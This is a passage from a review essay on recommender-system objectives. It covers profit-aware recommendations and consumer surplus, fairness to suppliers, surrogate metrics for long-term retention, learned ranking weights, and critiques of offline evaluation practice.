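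In the other experiment, films had visible, randomly set prices from $0.99 to $8.99, and the program maximised expected revenue. Average revenue rose from $1.33 to $1.71, while satisfaction was 4.04 against 4.13, again not a significant difference. The average price hardly changed. By the team's model, a film of middling rank brings in about $0.81 at the lowest price, $1.61 at $4.99 and $1.25 at the highest, so the program favoured mid-priced films and tended to leave out the cheapest and most expensive ones.

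These results are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they look. The 215 participants were split into at least seven groups of about 30 people each, and a real drop of 0.3 points could easily go undetected in groups that small. Participants also only said whether they would pay for a film, and nobody actually paid. Azaria and colleagues believed that the advantage would last over repeated use but didn't test this. They also warned the public, "users beware", because companies would be tempted to use their method.

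In a randomised trial, Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione (2016), in *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, sent real customers personalised email newsletters for nine weeks. Some customers got recommendations that balanced relevance with profit, and others got ones that ignored profit. The balanced recommendations increased purchasing and did not affect trust.

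*Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014), an earlier working paper on what appears to be the same trial, gives a slightly different account. The profit-based version matched a content-based recommender on usage and purchases but earned more per sale or from a better mix of sales, so total profit was higher. A survey after the trial found no significant difference in trust between the groups. Customers who received more accurate and more diverse recommendations tended to report more trust. This suggests that the balanced version did no visible damage partly because it still had to recommend relevant products.

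The trial is better evidence than the film study because customers spent their own money. But it tested a balance between profit and relevance, so it can't show that customers would tolerate recommendations based only on profit. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) reports a simulation in which balanced strategies did better than those based only on profit or only on consumers' interests. The profit-only strategy eventually did worst because trust fell.

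### What consumers lose without noticing

Economists can also measure harm using consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) estimated it in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* from a field experiment with a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service.

For six months, more than 600,000 households had a new "Good Deals" menu on their televisions. Each household saw 15 films in random order and randomly received either the usual prices or discounts averaging 25%. Because position and price were random, the team could separate their effects from the appeal of the films.

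Viewers were less sensitive to price when a film was in one of the first two positions. Among premium subscribers, a 10% price increase reduced sales by about 3% in later positions but by a little over 2% in the first two. This creates a conflict of interest, because the film that adds most to profit when the company moves it to a prominent position may not be the one that adds most to consumer surplus.

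The team then used these estimates to simulate different ways of ordering 1,000 random sets of 15 films. Prices stayed fixed, so any loss came from the order alone. On average, the most profitable order gave consumers 8.44% less surplus than the order that was best for them. In the worst case the loss was 28.7%. Total welfare, which adds the company's profit to consumer surplus, was 2.07% lower than its maximum. Using the order that was best for consumers would have cost the company 7.17% of its profit.

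However, the most profitable order gave consumers at least as much surplus as lists of the best-selling, most-rated or highest-rated films, and about as much as a system that matched films to the viewer's favourite genre. By these estimates, a company that switched from one of these ordinary recommenders to maximising profit would not make its customers worse off.

The percentages are less certain than they look. Despite the number of households, the menu produced only 2,238 sales, and the simulations relied on an estimated difference in price sensitivity of 0.074, with a standard error of 0.033. The effect of position also weakened in the later months, perhaps because viewers learned that prominent films weren't necessarily better.

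Even so, a loss of surplus is consistent with the earlier findings on satisfaction and trust. Suppose a viewer would pay up to $6 for a film that costs $3, and up to $5 for another that costs $4. The first would give a surplus of $3 and the second only $1. If the company earns more on the second film and lists it first, the viewer may rent it, enjoy it and give the list a good rating. The viewer has lost $2 of surplus but sees no reason to complain because they never compared the two films.

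People answer satisfaction surveys about the list they saw, and they lose trust only when they suspect that something is wrong. Measuring consumer surplus requires comparing their choice with one they might have made from a different list. As Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues point out, users can rarely make that comparison, because companies are unlikely to offer the list that is best for them. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a recommender designed to increase profit does not harm users.

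Surplus depends on what people will pay when they choose a film, so it can miss their disappointment after watching it. Whether the 8.44% counts as harm also depends on the alternative. For a company deciding whether to replace its best-seller list, the comparison with common systems matters most. The larger figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much better off consumers could be.

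### Fairness to artists and satisfaction of listeners

Suppliers' interests can conflict less with users' interests than the platform's profit does. In *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) studied the trade-off between relevance, fairness to suppliers such as artists, and user satisfaction. They used counterfactual evaluation, which estimates from recorded behaviour how people would have responded to different recommendations. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe the study as unusual in using logs from real A/B tests, and report its finding that more fairness may increase users' satisfaction and engagement.

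The finding on satisfaction needs more caution than the one on engagement. A log can record how much someone listened but not how much they enjoyed it, and people may leave music playing while they do something else. More listening is therefore not a very reliable proxy for satisfaction.

Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues asked listeners about two ways of promoting under-represented music and found that neither reduced satisfaction with the recommendation lists. One method made the recommendations less familiar, which gave listeners a sense of discovery that could raise their satisfaction. These findings give some independent support to the earlier studies in which people liked more diverse lists. They also suggest that platforms may be able to give lesser-known artists some help without making listeners less satisfied, although they don't show how much exposure those artists should get.

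### Evaluating a recommender for each stakeholder

The film and video-on-demand experiments compared the company's interests with those of its customers, but neither measured what happened to the suppliers. Even the "total welfare" in the video-on-demand study leaves out the studios that supplied the films.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader evaluation that covers users, suppliers, the platform and people affected indirectly through suppliers or users. For example, a songwriter earns royalties when the service recommends a singer's recording, and a child may read a book that a recommender suggested to a teacher. The evaluation also covers outside parties, such as government agencies that enforce laws against discrimination in hiring.

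Their method is to identify what each group values, turn those values into goals and then look for ways to measure them. In their invented example of a music service, songwriters want income and recognition, so the evaluators could measure royalties and how often playlists include their songs. Listeners' goals include enjoyment and personal development, which could be measured through ratings and musical knowledge. Concert venues want to sell tickets and plan their schedules, so ticket sales could be one measure for them. The evaluators report results for each group separately.

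A platform can balance these interests without adding every measure to its algorithm. For example, an evaluation could show that a change in ranking cut small artists' royalties. Managers would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, but they would not have to agree on weights before knowing how large the effects were.

Getting the data is a more immediate problem. Public datasets contain little or nothing about suppliers' income, and companies are often reluctant to discuss whose interests their recommenders serve. Burke and colleagues found a rare admission at the bottom of a Spotify web page, where the company says that it puts listener satisfaction first but that the cost of content and its potential to make money may influence recommendations in some cases. Publishing more detail is also risky, because suppliers who learn how the ranking works may misrepresent their items to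 rank higher. Burke and colleagues regard it as an open question how a platform can share results with suppliers without helping them do this.

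## Long-term goals and whether several measures are better than one proxy

A recommender optimized only for profit can do well for a while and then lose money as customers stop trusting it. Time horizon objectives concern such conflicts between improving a platform's figures now and keeping its users later.

### Short-term gains and later costs

Besides the hotel site that promotes discounted rooms, Jannach and Abdollahpouri give examples from news and music. A news site can raise its click-through rate with clickbait headlines and celebrity gossip, but readers disappointed by the articles may stop trusting the recommendations. A music service can avoid skipped songs by playing artists its listeners already know, but those listeners discover little and may eventually leave.

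These examples are plausible, but they aren't measured effects, and short-term and long-term goals don't always conflict. Jannach and Abdollahpouri note that companies sometimes encourage engagement now because they expect it to help them keep customers later. The click-through rate doesn't distinguish clicks on good articles, which may build a habit, from clicks on misleading headlines, which may break one.

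Most academic research can't tell the two apart, because it tests a recommender once on a fixed set of past data. Companies run A/B tests, but these last from a few weeks to several months. Netflix treats retention, the share of subscribers who stay, as a main measure of success, but has found it hard to link changes in it to changes in the recommender. Most subscribers stay anyway, so a test needs a very large sample. Suppose 95% of subscribers renew each month and a better recommender would raise that to 95.1%. A standard test would need about 740,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

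### Surrogates for long-term outcomes

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, measured how rarely and slowly occasional visitors become frequent ones on a platform with billions of users. Of the 2 million occasional visitors they followed, about 2.3% (46,000 people) had become frequent visitors after five months. In a longer analysis, the change took 15 weeks on average, though some people made it in less than a month and others went back and forth first. A person may see thousands of recommendations in 15 weeks, and a program has no obvious way to tell which ones contributed to the change.

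Engineers use surrogates, which are quicker measures that stand in for a slow outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. A useful surrogate must respond to recommendations more directly than the final outcome does, and raising it must improve that outcome.

For each two-week period, Wang and colleagues measured how varied a user's consumption was, how often the user returned to the same item or topic, how much of each item they consumed, and how soon they came back to pages such as the home page. They then compared occasional visitors who became frequent ones with those who didn't. Several patterns, including more diverse consumption, predicted who would visit more often. The team then rewarded a recommender for encouraging these patterns. They report that this improved long-term experience in live experiments,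 by which they mean that people returned to the platform more.

The live experiments are important because behavior that predicts more frequent visits may not cause them. Someone who takes up a new hobby may explore more topics and also visit more often, but showing varied topics to somebody else may not make them visit more.

The choice of formula also matters. One of the team's diversity measures, entropy, is 0.69 for a user who divides their viewing equally between two topics and 1.61 for one who divides it equally among five. Another measure depends only on how evenly a user spreads their viewing over the topics they watch, so both users get the same score. A recommender can raise either measure by evening out a user's viewing over the same topics, but only entropy also tends to rise with the number of topics.

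Surrogates can also shorten an experiment. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term proxies into one estimate of a long-term effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* applies a related method to two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, and gets better estimates than existing methods. In these cases, several measures together predict a single goal better than one would. But these methods generally rely on the past relationship between the proxies and the goal. If people who clicked more used to return more, a model fitted to data from that period could wrongly predict that clickbait will bring people back.

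### How weights decide a ranking

A platform that predicts several kinds of behaviour still has to put its items in one order, usually by means of a weighted sum. Suppose a video app predicts that a user will click on item X with probability 0.30 and share it with probability 0.02. For item Y the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05. If a click has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of $w$, the scores are:

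$$X=0.30+0.02w,\qquad Y=0.20+0.05w$$

Y overtakes X when $w$ exceeds about 3.3. With $w=2$, X scores 0.34 and Y scores 0.30, and with $w=5$, X scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.45. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the order changes only because the company values a share more.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the Indian social media company ShareChat, notes that public accounts describe Facebook's and TikTok's systems in this way, and that Twitter published its exact weights. It also cites a 2021 *Washington Post* article about Facebook headlined "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'".

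### Learning the weights from a North Star metric

Jeunen and colleagues cite Jannach and Abdollahpouri's survey for the types of objective a recommender may have, and study how to weight them. Their short-video recommender predicts nine behaviours, including viewing, liking, sharing and ending the session. Engineers had originally chosen the weights that correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of live tests. This worked, but it was slow and expensive because there are many possible combinations of weights.

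The new method starts with an experiment. For three weeks, the team gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded what they did. From such a log, a program can estimate how well a new way of choosing weights would have performed:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)}{\pi_0(a_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $a_i$ is the set of weights used in record $i$ and $r_i$ is the reward that followed, such as whether the user came back. $\pi_0(a_i)$ is how likely the experiment was to pick those weights, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)$ is how likely the new method would be to pick them. If the experiment used a setting for 10% of users and the new method would use it for 30%, each of those users counts three times. (The team used a variant that divides by the sum of these ratios, which makes the estimate steadier.)

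A setting can look good because a few users who happened to get it were unusually active. A program that searches for the highest estimate tends to pick such settings. Jeunen and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They instead maximise a cautious lower bound on the estimate, which gives a lower score to settings with little evidence. This guards against statistical error in estimating the reward, but the reward itself may still be a poor proxy for what users want.

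Retention was too noisy to learn from. The confidence interval for the new weights included improvements of up to 300%, which no change in recommendations could plausibly achieve. The team therefore used a "learnt reward", a metric fitted to past A/B tests so that it would less often miss a real change in the North Star metric or show it in the wrong direction.

They then compared the learned weights with the existing ones in two-week A/B tests on two platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users. On platform B, they learned separate weights for different video feeds. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative change were:

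| Measure | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The learned reward rose on both platforms, but retention clearly rose only on platform B, and that increase may have been very small. Small gains can still be valuable at this scale, and the old weights were hard to beat because engineers had already tuned them for retention. "Retention" here means using the app again the next day, so the tests don't show whether anyone stayed for a year. Jeunen and colleagues describe the gains on platform B as an important improvement to users' experience, but all four measures record only how much people used the app, not whether they were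 glad they used it.

The system has nine predictions but, in effect, one objective. If sharing angry videos raised the learned reward, the method would increase the weight on sharing, and the other eight predictions would not prevent it. Spotify's system for choosing the mix of music and podcasts has the same structure, with a single engagement reward. Setting the weights automatically means managers don't have to agree on all nine, but it makes the choice of the one metric more important.

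### Easy measurements and abstraction traps

Jannach and Bauer (2020) argue in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* that recommender research relies too heavily on whatever is easy to measure. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense said to have made the same mistake during the Vietnam War. Of 117 recommender papers at two major AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, more than 92% used only offline experiments. At RecSys, the field's own conference, almost three in four did.

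The recommender that does best in offline tests can be the wrong one to use. Jannach and Bauer describe a study of a news site in which recommending the most popular articles did best on past data, but a more adaptive method did much better with live readers. They are equally critical of click-through rate, which a site can raise with clickbait or by moving the recommendations to a better position on the page.

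Adding more measures doesn't solve this if the new ones are just as convenient and untested. Jannach and Bauer welcome the growing use of diversity and novelty scores, but found little or no evidence that most of these scores match what people perceive. They want researchers to check that a diversity score matches users' judgements, and that more diversity improves users' experience, before claiming that a higher score means better recommendations.

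Jannach and Abdollahpouri make a similar point in their survey, using the term "abstraction traps", which Selbst and colleagues introduced in 2019 for research on fair machine learning. To make a general method, researchers leave out the details of a particular service, assume that a formula captures what matters, and improve its result. They may then be unable to tell whether users of a real service would benefit. For instance, researchers can match a list precisely to a user's past tastes without finding out whether people prefer such lists. Jannach and Abdollahpouri consider fairness harder still, because researchers don't agree on what they are trying to measure.

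*Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations* (Jesse, Bauer and Jannach, 2022) tested the most common diversity measure, the average similarity between pairs of items in a list. In four studies with more than 500 participants in total, the researchers showed people lists of films or recipes with different levels of computed similarity and asked how diverse the lists seemed. For both films and recipes, they found a version of the measure that correlated well with people's answers. But different ways of computing similarity produced different perceptions, and a version that worked for one domain did not necessarily work for the other.

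Earlier research that Jannach and Abdollahpouri review suggests that how well a diversity measure matches people's perceptions can depend on the data it uses and on the audience. In one study, a measure based on recipes' photographs matched people's sense of a list's diversity better than one based on ingredients. In another, on electronic music, the computed measures matched perceptions particularly well for participants aged 18 to 35 from Western, educated societies.

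Diversity scores can therefore be valid proxies, but researchers have to validate them for each use. Even a valid score only shows how varied a list seems to users. A person can see that a list is diverse and still prefer a narrower one.

### When several objectives help

The best argument for using several objectives is that a single score can hide a loss. Suppose a change to a news site raises clicks by 10% and lowers the share of readers who return the next month by 2%. If the site measures only clicks, it will adopt the change. Measuring both reveals the conflict, and a rule that the return rate must not fall would block the change regardless of the gain in clicks. A weighted sum gives much weaker protection, because equal weights would produce a net gain of 8 points and the site would still adopt the change.

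Several measures also help when they fail in different ways. Ranking articles by clicks favors misleading headlines, while ranking them by reading time favors long articles. An article that does well on both measures is more likely to be good than one that does well on only one. Likes, comments and shares are less useful together because they can all fail on the same post. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, describe how a social media recommender could learn that controversial or hateful posts attract many comments. Such posts may well attract shares and repeat visits too, so adding those measures to the formula could make the recommender favor the posts even more.

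Using several measures also does not protect a goal that none of them covers. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) discusses apps that suggest places to go. These apps may use popularity, ratings and distance without estimating whether the trip is worth making. They also learn from people's past choices, which reflect habit and temptation as well as what is good for those people.

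Uğurel and Yabe propose two tests that an app could apply before suggesting an outing. The outing passes the first if it is likely enough to be worth more than the cost of getting there, and the second if it is nearly as good as the best alternative. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth $30 to a user but costs $25 in time and fuel, while a nearby café is worth $15 and costs $3. The restaurant passes the first test with a net benefit of $5. It is $7 worse than the café, so it fails the second if the app allows a shortfall of at most $5. The app can then suggest somewhere else or nothing.

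In this example, one measure of net benefit is more useful than several measures of popularity and taste, but it is hard to obtain. Uğurel and Yabe test their approach in a simulation, where they know how much each invented traveller enjoys each place. A real app would have to estimate this, probably from the same imperfect records of behaviour.

Returning to a single measure doesn't remove the need for weights either. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that average accuracy contains a judgement about whose interests count, because it gives everyone's correct predictions the same value. Suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time for the 90% of users with mainstream tastes and 50% of the time for the rest. A new version raises the first figure to 92% and lowers the second to 40%. Average accuracy rises from 86% to 86.8%, although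 recommendations get worse for the users who were already served worst. A company that weighs several objectives openly at least has to notice that it is making this kind of choice.

The number of measures therefore matters less than how they fail and what the company does with them. If a company measures nine kinds of engagement and weights them to increase engagement, it has something closer to one proxy than to nine goals. Two measures may do better if one records something the company would otherwise sacrifice and a fall in that measure can stop a launch.

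### Calls for user studies, and the response

Jannach and Abdollahpouri's remedy is to involve more people in evaluation and more companies in research. They admit that few studies have done so. Their examples are the film experiment on hidden agendas, the newsletter trial and the study of music-streaming logs. They doubt whether the music-streaming study measured satisfaction.

Jannach and Bauer suggest why there are so few such studies. When they raised the problem at conferences, colleagues typically agreed but said they would need a real system or that user studies were difficult. Offline papers can also be easier to publish because reviewers accept the standard procedure, while researchers who run a user study may have to defend every design choice.

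Later evidence suggests little has changed. Jannach and colleagues found no user studies among 65 recommender papers presented between 2022 and 2024 at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, and they see no sign yet of a turning point. In 2025, Said, Pera and Ekstrand wrote in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that standard practice "has changed little" and that measures of diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare. They cite a review of evaluation-focused papers from 2017 to 2022, where one might expect the most care. Of those papers, 32% used a single metric and more than 70% used three or fewer.

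These figures don't establish a trend, because they come from different conferences and kinds of paper, and SIGIR may attract particularly technical work. The critics are also a small group. Jannach co-wrote the survey and both papers that counted conference articles, and Said co-wrote two of the critiques. Still, the absence of user studies in 65 papers is hard to explain by the choice of conference alone.

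Some researchers are trying to make studies with real users easier to run. Said, Pera and Ekstrand point to shared platforms such as Informfully and POPROX, but say the field has yet to adopt such platforms consistently. Ekstrand helped develop POPROX.
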